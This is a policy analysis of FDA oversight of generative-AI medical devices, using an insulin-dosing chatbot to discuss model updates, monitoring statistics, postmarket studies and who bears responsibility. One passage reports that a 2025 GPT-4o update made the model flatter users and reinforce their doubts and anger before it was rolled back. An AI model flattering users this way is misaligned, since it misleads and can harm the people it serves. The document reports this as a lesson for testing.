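That approach seems reasonable for a narrow device with fixed dosing rules, because tests can cover most of what its language model has to do. It is riskier for the insulin chatbot, since a new model could pass every test and still handle untested messages differently from the old one.

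The FDA has not said which changes a maker could just document, which belong in a plan and which need authorization before release. For the chatbot, the maker could reasonably correct a spelling mistake on its own authority, put annual guideline updates in a plan, and ask the FDA before replacing the model that calculates doses. Prompt edits are harder to classify because their effects are harder to predict. A maker could earn more freedom to make them by recording what it expected each edit to do and showing, over dozens of edits, that test results matched its expectations.

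### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Pinning means fixing a device to one version of a model. For example, when OpenAI released a new GPT-4 version in June 2023, software that requested "gpt-4" moved to it automatically two weeks later, while software that requested the dated version "gpt-4-0314" kept the old one.

OpenAI at first planned to withdraw the old version that September, three months after announcing the new one. After feedback from developers, it postponed the withdrawal until June 2024 at the earliest. The chatbot's maker could not count on a similar extension.

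Other suppliers have promised less notice. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The FDA's target for deciding on a 510(k) is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the device maker to answer questions. If the replacement model needed a new clearance, the maker could lose the old model before it had permission to use the new one.

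The maker could negotiate a longer notice period, or keep a second model tested and ready. It could also build the chatbot on an open model and run that model on its own servers, so that no supplier could retire it. The maker would then have to run and secure those servers, and would still have to replace the model if better ones made its error rate hard to defend.

Hall Render advises companies to look at audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans in the contract, as well as notice of changes. The definition of a "change" is especially important, because a contract that covered only new model weights would let the supplier alter a filter or reorganize its servers without telling the device maker. The maker also needs access to the new version before the old one is withdrawn, so that it can run both on the same cases.

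### Finding silent changes and undoing them

Scheduled test runs can reveal changes a supplier does not announce. Suppose such a change makes the chatbot fail on 3 percent of cases like those in the maker's collection. A nightly run of 100 randomly chosen cases has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of including at least one that now fails. If the change makes the chatbot fail on only 0.3 percent of cases, the chance is 26 percent.

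Repeating the same 100 cases every night would not improve those odds, because if the set contains no affected cases, repeating it will never reveal the change. The maker could instead store the original version's answers to 3,000 cases and test a different 100 each night, covering them all in a month. It would repeat any failed cases before concluding that the model had changed.

If the change is harmful, the quickest remedy may be to roll back to the previous version. Under the 2017 guidance, restoring the cleared specifications does not need a new 510(k). If the maker rolls back to reduce a risk to health, it may have to report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. The maker also needs to have kept the old prompt, documents and filters, because the old model may never have been tested with a new prompt. It cannot roll back if the supplier has already retired the old model.

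Suppliers sometimes roll back their own changes. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT three days after finishing its release, because the update had made the model flatter users and reinforce their doubts and anger. OpenAI said its usual pre-release tests had generally looked good. A device maker that tested only medical accuracy might also have missed the problem, even though it could have been very important for a therapy device.

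### Why equal scores can hide new errors

Suppose the supplier is retiring the chatbot's model, and the maker runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cases. Each answers 950 correctly. The scores suggest that the switch makes no difference, but matching the answers case by case shows that it does:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 920 | 30 |
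| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 20 |

The new version corrects 30 errors and introduces 30 others. If the corrected errors were mostly needless referrals, and 12 of the new ones are missed emergencies, the switch would make the chatbot more dangerous. The maker can find this out only by reading the 30 cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Some of those cases may have changed by chance. Suppose the old version always gets 880 of the cases right and 20 wrong, and has a 70 percent chance of answering each of the other 100 correctly. It would average 950 correct answers. If the maker ran it twice, about 21 cases (100 × 0.7 × 0.3) would still go from right to wrong. The maker should compare repeated runs of the old version to see how much variation is normal, and then run the changed cases several times on both versions. If the old version answers a case correctly ten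 times out of ten and the new version only two, the loss is real.

Pairing also makes it easier to detect an overall decline. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the cases on which the versions differ:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of cases that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. In the example both are 30, so the result is zero. The test correctly finds no net change, but it gives a missed emergency the same weight as a needless referral.

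Now suppose the new version corrects only 10 errors and introduces 30, so its score is 930. If the maker analyzed the two scores as though they came from unrelated sets of cases, a gap at least this large between equally good versions would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, and the maker might dismiss the drop. McNemar's test gives 400 ÷ 40 = 10, and a result at least that extreme would arise by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

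A maker could test a changed device "against the same capabilities," as the FDA suggests, and report equal scores for every capability, yet still have introduced dangerous errors within each one. A stronger condition for release would limit any overall decline and list critical cases on which the new version may not make any new, repeatable error.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

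A device maker often cannot tell the FDA how its foundation model works because the supplier keeps much of that information secret. The FDA is therefore considering voluntary, confidential filings called Foundation Model Device Master Files. Both model developers and companies that host models could submit them. A device maker would need the file holder's permission to cite a file, and FDA reviewers could consult the file without showing it to the device maker.

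In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or methods to the drug companies that buy the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what is in them. The agency already has a master file program for devices. According to Innolitics, the minutes of a 2024 pre-submission show that FDA staff suggested using it for a foundation model.

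The file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its guardrails and its known failures in health care. Innolitics and Hall Render also list test results for different groups of patients, whether audit logs are available, and commitments to give notice of updates. Covington says one possible format is a model card, a summary that developers write about their model. Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

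Developers may see little reason to take part. In Question 25, as Innolitics quotes it, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices probably bring in a small share of a large AI company's revenue. The company would have to write the file, revise it for every new version and answer the FDA's questions. Details about training data could be sensitive even in a confidential file, and promising notice of updates would limit the company's freedom to change a model that millions of other people use.

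Model developers have some reasons to file. One document could save them from answering separate requests from dozens of device makers, and Innolitics argues that they could use this kind of disclosure to stand out from competitors. Developers would have more reason to file if the FDA reviewed devices faster when their suppliers had done so, but faster review would also pressure device makers to choose a model because its developer had filed.

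Confidentiality might persuade developers to file, but it would make the file less useful for monitoring. A device maker that cannot read the file cannot use its list of known failures to choose test cases, and would not learn from it that an update was coming, so it would still need its own contract with the supplier. The FDA would benefit more. Each device maker needs permission to cite a file, so the agency would have a record of which devices use the same model and could warn the other makers when one found a fault.

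### What respondents want

In its reply to the 2026 paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for postmarket controls that depend on a device's risk and intended use. Under that approach, the FDA would not review every model update, and a new model that only rewords reminders would face lighter checks than one that sets insulin doses. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, foundation model providers and health care systems, whose interests may conflict over model updates. For example, a long notice period before an update protects device manufacturers by restricting model providers.

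Provider groups have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Changes to a device or its model strongly support their argument, because a hospital usually cannot tell when a prompt or model has changed. But the device maker, which has the legal duty, may get its model from another company. If that supplier changes the model without notice, the device maker may know no more than the hospital does.

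Respondents had already disagreed about whether the FDA needs new tools. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in comments after the 2024 committee meeting, AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers before and after sale were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. AdvaMed's position is stronger for changes that a device maker plans itself, which the quality rules and predetermined plans already provide a way to handle, than for changes by a supplier that has made no commitments to the maker.

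Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" about how devices evolve. If a chatbot runs on a model hosted by a supplier, its maker could report only the changes that the supplier disclosed or that its own tests detected.

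## Should the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring?

In Question 18, the FDA raises the idea of accepting less certainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Whether patients would be better off depends on how many of them a hidden fault would harm before someone stopped it, and on whether the FDA could hold a company to its promise to monitor the device once it was on sale.

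### The case for the exchange

Innolitics gives the fullest argument in favor. It says a premarket study covers one model version and one test population, both fixed months before launch. By the time patients use the product, the supplier may have released a new model and the maker may have rewritten the prompt. A large study of the insulin chatbot, finished in 2026, could be a poor guide to the version on sale in 2028.

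Some failures also appear only once a device is in use. The hospital association told the FDA in 2025 that this happens because of the way AI tools adapt, 24x7 reported. Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Robert Califf, then at the FDA, wrote in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024) that repeated local monitoring should be central to the development of health AI.

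Requiring more evidence before sale can also harm companies and patients. Innolitics warns that paying for premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, whereas a company can pay for monitoring out of its sales. Patients are harmed if a good product arrives late or never. If the insulin chatbot would prevent some dangerous blood sugar lows among people who can't get an appointment with a specialist, a year-long study before sale would let those lows continue for another year. The FDA has similar concerns. Crowell & Moring quote its commitment to "least burdensome approaches" both before and after sale.

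Many of those making this case, including device makers and consultancies like Innolitics, would profit from it. That doesn't make them wrong, but Innolitics weakens its own case when it writes of monitoring that "any serious manufacturer will run it after v1.0 ships anyway." If so, the FDA would give up premarket evidence but would gain extra monitoring only from less serious manufacturers, which are the most likely to neglect it.

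It is also unclear how many products the cost of evidence keeps off the market. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with functions the FDA doesn't regulate until the agency clarifies what it will require. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The FDA could give those companies clear rules without asking for less evidence.

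### The case against

People who join a clinical study give consent, and staff watch them for signs of harm. Someone whose doctor prescribes an authorized chatbot would reasonably assume that the FDA had already decided it was safe enough. If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring, that patient would be helping to supply the missing evidence, perhaps without knowing it.

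Supporters can reply that this happens with every new device, because no premarket study is complete. The FDA could also ask makers to state in the labeling what they haven't yet tested. That would help a clinician choosing between products more than it would help a patient who is vomiting on a Friday night and wants to know what dose to take.

Failures that appear only in use are a reason to add monitoring, but they don't justify dropping premarket studies, which are meant to find other kinds of failure. Only the arguments about cost, delay and studies going out of date support doing less before sale. The last of these gives limited support, because a maker that has switched models needs to test the new version and could run at least part of that test before releasing it.

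Monitoring may also work less well in practice than in theory. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the FDA's attention to the subject because "monitoring standards are still looser than they should be." She thinks vendors are responsible for selling products that keep working, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening."

Under political pressure, the FDA might find it easier to relax its requirements before sale than to enforce new ones afterward. The Trump administration has called for faster adoption of AI, and Innolitics writes that the acting FDA commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, presented the discussion paper as part of a push to get AI medical products to market sooner. But Levy Friedman points out that the FDA has so far loosened its rules mainly for wellness products and has not changed how it regulates AI that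 counts as a medical device.

### What respondents said in 2026

Most of the groups' public positions are about risk and responsibility in general. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* (2026) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. In Vaidya's report, provider groups demand that technology companies take responsibility for their products. Both positions are compatible with accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring for some devices but not for others.

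The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction," could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. It also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medication immediately. By that reasoning, the insulin chatbot would be among the worst devices for which to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring.

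The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would produce reliable enough evidence. This method could reduce the need to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring. A clinic could send each patient's message to both a nurse and the insulin chatbot, and pass on only the nurse's reply. The maker would see how its product handles real messages, including unusual ones, and no patient would act on a bad answer from the chatbot. The method is weaker for conversations because the patient's next message would respond to the nurse, so the maker would learn much more about the chatbot's first replies than about its later ones.

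### What the FDA can already do

The idea behind Question 18 is already law for the riskiest devices. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to consider whether postmarket controls could reduce the effectiveness data it needs for premarket approval. Lenz points to the agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks in premarket approval and De Novo decisions, which allows authorization when questions about effectiveness remain and postmarket data could resolve them. Under further guidance from 2019, reviewers should consider how much patients need the device, whether a premarket study is feasible, and how likely later data are to resolve the uncertainty.

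But Lenz writes that, in her experience, the device center has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off." This is one specialist's impression, and she gives no count of cases, though she works on such submissions. She adds that if the FDA accepted the trade-off for generative AI, it might do the same for other kinds of device. The answers to Question 18 could therefore also affect patients who don't use generative AI devices.

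The FDA has three main ways to make a company collect evidence after sale:

| Tool | Devices covered | What the FDA can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 522 order | Some Class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences | Postmarket surveillance, ordered at authorization or later | Usually lasts no more than 36 months, and the maker has up to 15 months to begin |
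| Post-approval study | Devices with premarket approval | A study as a condition of approval | Does not cover devices that came through the 510(k) or De Novo routes |
| Special controls | A whole type of Class II device | Rules for every device of that type, which can include surveillance or a patient registry | The FDA has to write them for the type, not for one company's gaps in evidence |

The other devices Section 522 covers are long-term implants, life-supporting devices used outside health care facilities, and devices that many children will use. The insulin chatbot would probably qualify because a wrong dose can kill. But if it handled 50,000 conversations a month and its maker took the full 15 months, it would handle 750,000 conversations before surveillance had to begin.

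The exchange would be hardest to enforce for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA can make a surveillance order a condition of clearance only for devices that many children are likely to use. For any other device, it could issue the order on the day of clearance, but the clearance would not depend on the results. If a company ignored the order, the FDA could pursue it for breaking the law, but that takes time, and the company would keep its clearance in the meantime.

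Special controls fit generative AI better. The FDA already uses one to require a performance plan for sepsis software, and a device that doesn't meet its special controls doesn't qualify for Class II. The agency could write controls for a new type of device, such as chatbots that calculate insulin doses, when the first one came through the De Novo route. Every later product of that type would have to meet them. But the agency could not easily ask for more monitoring from only the one company whose premarket evidence was thin.

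### Would the FDA need new powers?

The limits of these three tools suggest why Lenz thinks the FDA may need new authority for the postmarket ideas. The FDA has left that question open. It can require a lot from the maker of a Class III device, but it has no general power to clear a 510(k) device on condition that the maker re-benchmarks it every quarter and has clinicians read a sample of its conversations.

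Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* (2026) reports a more basic doubt among some lawyers, who question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States, not the FDA, license doctors. This objection seems weaker against monitoring than against licensing devices the way doctors are licensed, because a product intended to treat disease already meets the definition of a device, even if a doctor used to do the same job.

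Congress could close the largest gap with a short amendment letting the FDA attach monitoring conditions to a clearance. The law that funds much of the FDA's device review through company fees expires at the end of September 2027, and lawmakers often add other device policies when they renew it. Companies might accept the amendment if it came with less testing before sale, which is roughly the exchange that Question 18 describes.

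The FDA's TEMPO pilot already goes further than Question 18, because companies in it get early access and supply the evidence later. If the agency published how many participants finished collecting their data and how long they took, those figures would be better evidence on Question 18 than most comments.

### Have companies done the studies the FDA ordered?

The past record is mixed. In *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the studies the FDA had ordered over roughly the previous eight years:

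| | Post-approval studies | Section 522 surveillance studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 313 | 392 |
| Completed | 20% | About 2% |
| Ongoing | 72% | About 10% |
| Inactive | 8% | 88% |

The FDA considered 19 percent of the ongoing post-approval studies delayed and the rest to be making adequate progress. So most of these studies, which were conditions of approval, were on schedule, but the schedules were long. Vinay Rathi and colleagues (2015) looked at 28 high-risk devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Three to five years after approval, companies had completed only 6 of the 33 postmarket studies the agency had required.

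The figures for Section 522 look much worse, but they should be interpreted carefully. Most of those orders concerned surgical mesh and metal-on-metal hip implants, and a study could become inactive because the company had stopped selling the product or because the FDA had let the company combine several orders into one study. Taking a product off the market can be good for patients, but people who already have the implant still don't get the answers the study was meant to provide.

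A study can also start on time but lose many of its participants. When the FDA approved silicone breast implants from Allergan and Mentor in 2006, it required each company to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. By 2011, Allergan had two-year data on about 60 percent of its participants, and Mentor had three-year data on about 21 percent. With so many women missing, the studies could not reliably show how common rare complications were.

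Companies do not always meet simpler duties either. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million reports of device problems from manufacturers and could confirm that 71 percent had reached the FDA within the 30-day limit. Some of the others lacked usable dates, so the true share may be higher.

Heart valves are the best example on the other side. In 2011 the FDA approved the Sapien valve, which doctors insert through an artery, for patients too ill for open surgery. A national registry then recorded how patients did. In 2013 the agency used the registry's data to drop the label's restriction on where in the body doctors could insert the valve, so the company did not need a new trial for each route. But the FDA already had strong evidence from a randomized trial, and hospitals had a financial reason to send in data, because Medicare paid for the procedure only if they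 took part in a registry.

This record applies to some kinds of chatbot monitoring more than others. Most of the older studies had to recruit patients and bring them back for years. A chatbot's maker already has the conversations and can rerun a benchmark without recruiting patients, so it has fewer excuses for delay. Finding out whether patients were injured is much more like the breast implant studies, because it depends on patients and hospitals that may not respond.

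### Is it easier to stop a chatbot than an implant?

Someone has to act on the serious problems that monitoring finds, and this can take years, as it did with surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. The FDA let these products onto the market through the 510(k) route. It first warned publicly about complications in 2008 and ordered surveillance studies in 2012. Many companies then stopped selling the mesh, but the last two continued until April 2019, when the FDA ordered them to stop because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

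The courts have also limited how the FDA can reverse a clearance. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not rescind its clearance of a knee implant just because it had decided the clearance was a mistake. It had to go through the formal process for changing a device's class, with notice and public comment. The FDA can order a recall much faster, but only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. A chatbot that merely performed worse than expected might not meet that test.

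Supporters of the exchange can fairly answer that software is easier to withdraw than an implant, because a maker that hosts its product could switch off dose recommendations within minutes. But the company would have to be willing to give up revenue on the basis of evidence that is often disputable. Some patients would also have come to depend on the product, and might guess at their doses if it suddenly disappeared.

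A maker could deal with part of this problem before launch by agreeing in writing to suspend a function if a particular measure crossed a fixed limit. The decision to suspend would then follow a rule the company accepted before it had sales to protect.

### How much harm a delay allows

The cost of a hidden fault is easy to estimate once someone has chosen the numbers:

excess harmful outputs = uses per month × excess rate × months until patients stop receiving them

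The excess rate is the difference between the true rate of harmful outputs and the rate the FDA expected when it authorized the device. Suppose patients use the insulin chatbot 50,000 times a month, and 1.5 percent of its replies are harmful when premarket tests suggested 1 percent. If it takes three months to find and stop the problem, the result is 50,000 × 0.005 × 3 = 750 extra harmful outputs. Other combinations look like this:

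| Excess rate | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6 | 25 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 58 | 250 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 231 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The table assumes steady use. If use started at 50,000 and doubled every month, the three-month figure at 0.5 percent would be 1,750.

The delay lasts until patients stop receiving the bad advice, which may be long after the maker notices it. In the earlier control chart example, it took about nine weeks to detect a rise in harmful advice from 2 to 3 percent. At 50,000 uses a month, that would mean about 1,040 extra harmful outputs. If the repair needed a new 510(k), and the maker left the chatbot running for the 90 days the FDA aims to take to review it, the total would be around 2,500. In this example, a promise to suspend the function once the problem is detected would prevent more harm than a faster chart.

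The seriousness of the outputs matters even more. If one in 20 harmful replies about insulin leads to a serious injury, the 750 replies would cause about 38. For a chatbot that advises on poison ivy creams, the figure might be one in 1,000, and the same 750 replies would probably cause one serious injury or none.

### Comparing the harm with the benefit of earlier sale

A fair test also has to count the patients whom an earlier launch would help. Suppose the FDA could ask for a 12-month study of the insulin chatbot that would reveal the fault if there is one. All the following numbers are invented:

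- There is a 30 percent chance that the chatbot has the fault.
- Without the fault, it prevents two serious injuries a month that its users would otherwise have had.
- With the fault, it causes 12.5 extra injuries a month (one in 20 of the 250 extra harmful outputs), or 10.5 after subtracting the two it prevents.

If the FDA skips the study, and D is the number of months needed to find and stop the fault, then on average:

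injuries prevented = 0.7 × 2 × 12 = 16.8

injuries caused = 0.3 × 10.5 × D = 3.15 × D

Selling early prevents as many injuries as it causes when D is about 5.3 months. If monitoring stops the fault in three months, selling early prevents about seven more injuries than it causes. If monitoring takes six months, selling early causes about two more injuries than it prevents. Raising the chance of a fault to 50 percent reduces the break-even delay to 2.3 months.

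This calculation treats an injury the chatbot causes as equal to one it prevents. Many people would not, especially since the two injuries would happen to different patients. The result also depends heavily on the chance of a fault, which the FDA learns about mainly from premarket testing. Reducing that testing would therefore make it harder to know whether the exchange is safe.

### When would the exchange make sense?

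Whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale depends largely on whether a premarket study would have found a given fault. Clinicians would need to grade about 2,800 conversations to have an 80 percent chance of telling a harm rate of 1.5 percent from one of 1 percent. A maker could get those conversations from shadow deployment and from actors playing patients, without exposing anyone to bad advice. It is therefore hard to justify leaving a fault this common to be discovered in patients after sale.

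The FDA would, however, give up very little protection against rare faults by accepting a smaller study. If the chatbot makes a particular deadly mistake once in 50,000 conversations, a study of 2,800 conversations would have only about a 5 percent chance of including it. Good monitoring of injuries would be the only realistic way to find such a mistake.

If the FDA accepted an early launch, it could ask for most of the clinician review to happen at the beginning. At 50,000 uses a month, 2,800 conversations would accumulate in less than two days, so the pace would depend on how fast clinicians can read them. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 470 hours, or four weeks for ten clinicians working 12 hours a week. Limiting the first month to 5,000 uses would still supply enough conversations and would reduce that month's extra harmful outputs from 250 to 25. A small launch with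 heavy early review would therefore be much safer than a large launch with the same amount of review spread over a year.

The exchange is easiest to defend for low-risk devices, where a fault does little harm even if it goes unnoticed for a long time. But those devices probably wouldn't need an expensive premarket study anyway, so their makers would save the least. The savings are largest for products like the insulin chatbot, where a fault that goes unnoticed for a few months can injure dozens of people. Innolitics presents the exchange as better for both industry and the FDA, but for high-risk devices that depends on fast detection and a firm commitment to stop.

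The exchange is also a poor fit for gaps in evidence that are known before sale. If the maker has little evidence about patients with kidney disease, the FDA could first authorize the chatbot for other patients and have it refer those with kidney disease to a clinician. The maker could study that group in shadow deployment while selling the chatbot for use by the others, then apply to include them. Some patients would not know they had kidney disease, or would not mention it, so the chatbot would have to ask, and reviewers would have to check that it did.

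## Who should do the monitoring, and who should pay for it?

Someone has to monitor a device for as long as it is on sale, whatever the FDA decides on Question 18. The agency asks how device makers should share that work with clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency also asks what responsibility health systems have after they deploy a device, and what responsibility vendors have if they don't own the underlying model.

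The party that monitors a device might not be the one that pays for the monitoring or the one that is liable when something goes wrong. For example, a maker might pay hospitals to review the device's conversations, and a patient could still sue the maker.

### What each party can see and do

Suppose a clinic prescribes the insulin chatbot to its patients:

| Party | What it can see | What it can do about a problem |
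|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Conversations, software versions and complaints | Correct, restrict or withdraw the chatbot for everyone |
| Clinic or hospital | Its own patients' records and outcomes | Warn its patients, stop prescribing the chatbot, report injuries |
| Individual clinician | One patient at a time | Question a dose, tell the maker |
| Foundation model developer | Its own updates and server faults | Delay or reverse an update, warn device makers |
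| Professional society | Published studies, and any data its members send | Write clinical standards, run a registry |
| Standards body | Methods that companies and experts propose | Define how to measure performance |
| Patient | What happened after the advice | Stop using the chatbot, complain, report to the FDA |

The best argument for giving the maker most of the work is that it already has the conversations and only it can correct the chatbot for every patient at once. The FDA seems to lean the same way, writing that manufacturers will need to consider how to monitor "the GenAI-enabled device, and the underlying foundation model as applicable" (quoted in Digital Health Insights). The drawback is that the maker would be responsible for finding faults when finding them costs it money.

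A hospital knows what happened to its patients and doesn't profit from the product's sales. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert that the health records company Epic supplied to hospitals across the country. Over about 38,000 hospitalizations, the alert missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic's figures suggested. The alert used an older kind of AI, but the study shows that a well-equipped hospital can find such problems by checking a vendor's product against its own records.

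In 2024, members of the FDA's advisory committee suggested several local checks, including auditing data at each institution, tracking the percentage of misinterpretations there, and comparing local data with the data used to train the model, according to RAPS. A hospital could do the first two alone, but it would need help from the device maker, and probably from the foundation model's developer, to compare its data with the training data.

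The committee did not settle whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable. RAPS reported that members disagreed, and that some doubted the FDA should be involved, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national "because value sets are often local."

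According to the FDA's summary, Thomas Radman asked whether a device that works well at some hospitals should be fully recalled because of poor results at one site. Keith Dreyer, a radiologist, suggested that the agency consider "deployer" responsibilities for local users. The FDA has little direct power over hospitals, but it might be able to impose such responsibilities by regulating the device. Section 520(e) of the device law lets it restrict how a device is sold or used if the device would not otherwise be reasonably safe and effective.

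A foundation model's developer knows about an update before anyone else, but may know nothing about its medical consequences. Some developers offer health companies contracts under which the developer keeps no record of conversations. These contracts protect patients' privacy, but a developer that had signed one could not review the insulin chatbot's conversations even if the FDA asked it to.

Professional societies and standards bodies have no conversations to review, but they could make other people's monitoring more useful. If a diabetes society wrote a grading rubric, a standards body defined a harmful reply, and two device makers used both, the rates of harmful replies they published would be comparable. Companies would have little reason to adopt the rubric or the definition unless the FDA, insurers or hospitals insisted.

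Patients may know things that no institution does. After the Friday-night conversation about vomiting, only the woman with ketoacidosis knew both what the chatbot had told her and what happened next.

### What respondents say about responsibility

By early November 2026, the FDA had received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and RAPS described the views in them as competing. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The total measures interest more than opinion, because one comment may come from a single patient and another from an association with thousands of members. The FDA has no legal duty to answer the comments, though it would have one if it had proposed a regulation.

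Provider groups want technology companies held responsible, but the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, would divide the responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief in which the AMA gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities and argues that each has to be accountable for its own.

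These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a maker can be responsible for whether the chatbot gives safe doses, and a clinic for whether it prescribes the chatbot to suitable patients. Responsibility is harder to assign when a failure involves both. For example, if a clinic gives the chatbot to patients with kidney disease, and the label mentions that group only in a footnote, each side could reasonably blame the other.

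Existing AMA policy is firmer on autonomous systems. It says their developers are best placed to manage liability for system failures and must accept it. By that principle, the maker of the insulin chatbot would carry more of the responsibility than the maker of a product like UpDoc, whose doses follow a plan that a clinician entered.

In its 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked for standards that specify performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users about performance over time. The disclosure requirement would address a weakness in monitoring by makers, because a hospital can't act on a decline that the maker has measured but not disclosed.

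The association also asked the FDA to confirm that such standards would not apply to administrative tools, or to the clinical decision support that Congress excluded from the device definition. It said hospitals often need these tools quickly and may use them for only a few months. Exempting a scheduling tool is sensible, but exempting clinical software would leave hospitals responsible for checking many of the products they use, and the association says in the same letter that some hospitals lack the staff to do it.

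AdvaMed says the existing rules are enough, which would leave the main duties with manufacturers. The group's membership complicates any position it takes on what a model's supplier owes a device maker. 24x7 reported in 2025 that the board advising on AdvaMed's AI policy included representatives of the device makers Siemens, Medtronic and Philips and the technology companies Microsoft, Google and Apple.

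The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has a similar mix of members, asks the FDA in its 2026 letter to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It also wants the framework to reflect the experience of health care providers, including whether the work is feasible for them. The request about standards concerns testing before sale, but companies would probably reuse the same tests afterward, so they would have helped write the tests their own products must keep passing. Excluding companies would be a mistake because they know the technology best, but clinicians and patients without a stake in the products should have a say in the passing scores.

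Foundation model developers have already assigned some of the responsibility through their terms of use. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from using its models to give tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." Anthropic's policy likewise called for a qualified professional to review such advice in many consumer products. A device maker that wanted its chatbot to set insulin doses without a clinician might therefore need special terms from the model's developer. The developer could use that negotiation to leave all the monitoring to the device maker.

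### How well can hospitals evaluate AI?

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65 percent used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had evaluated the models' accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and hospitals that belonged to a larger system were more likely to have done these checks.

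Hospital use of predictive AI was rising by 2024, when the federal health IT office found that 71 percent of hospitals had it in their electronic records. The figure was 86 percent for hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37 percent for independent ones. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79 percent reported some evaluation or monitoring after deployment.

The surveys don't show how good the evaluations were. A hospital could truthfully say it had evaluated a model after spending one afternoon reviewing the vendor's dashboard. The questions were about models that predict outcomes such as readmission, so hospitals can eventually check the predictions against patient records. Hospitals may find it harder to evaluate free-text advice.

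Careful evaluation takes time even at a leading center. Stanford researchers spent 115 person-hours over eight to ten months auditing two models that help decide which patients need a conversation about end-of-life care. A foundation model's supplier could release more than one update in that time. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in late 2024 that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The Michigan sepsis study suggests he was exaggerating, but few hospitals have comparable research departments.

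Small hospitals also have too few conversations to reliably detect a rise in the rate of harmful ones, and more staff would not solve that. Suppose a rural hospital's patients have 60 conversations a month with the insulin chatbot, and a clinician reads all of them. If 2 percent are harmful, she will find about one in a typical month. If the hospital raised an alarm whenever she found three or more, it would have a false alarm in about one month in eight. If the true rate doubled to 4 percent, the hospital would raise an alarm in only 43 percent of months.

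Fifty such hospitals would together have 3,000 conversations a month, enough to notice the doubling quickly. But pooling the data can hide a problem at one hospital. If the harm rate there reached 20 percent, perhaps because many of its patients speak a dialect the chatbot handles badly, the rate across all 50 would rise only from 2 to about 2.4 percent. The problem would be easy to notice in that hospital's own results, where 12 of 60 conversations would be harmful. So it makes sense to pool the data and also report each site's results separately.

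Hospitals will have some responsibilities even if manufacturers do most of the measuring. Hall Render advises organizations that use these tools to plan for local validation, output review, staff training, incident reporting and coordination with manufacturers. A small hospital could probably manage a shorter version, with a named person who collects complaints and knows how to reach the manufacturer.

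### What would monitoring cost?

The cost of clinician review depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be, and only slightly on how many people use the device. If the insulin chatbot's maker pays clinicians $150 an hour to read 400 conversations a month, at ten minutes each, the review takes about 67 hours and costs $10,000 a month. That is 50 cents per patient per month if the chatbot has 20,000 patients, and $20 if it has 500.

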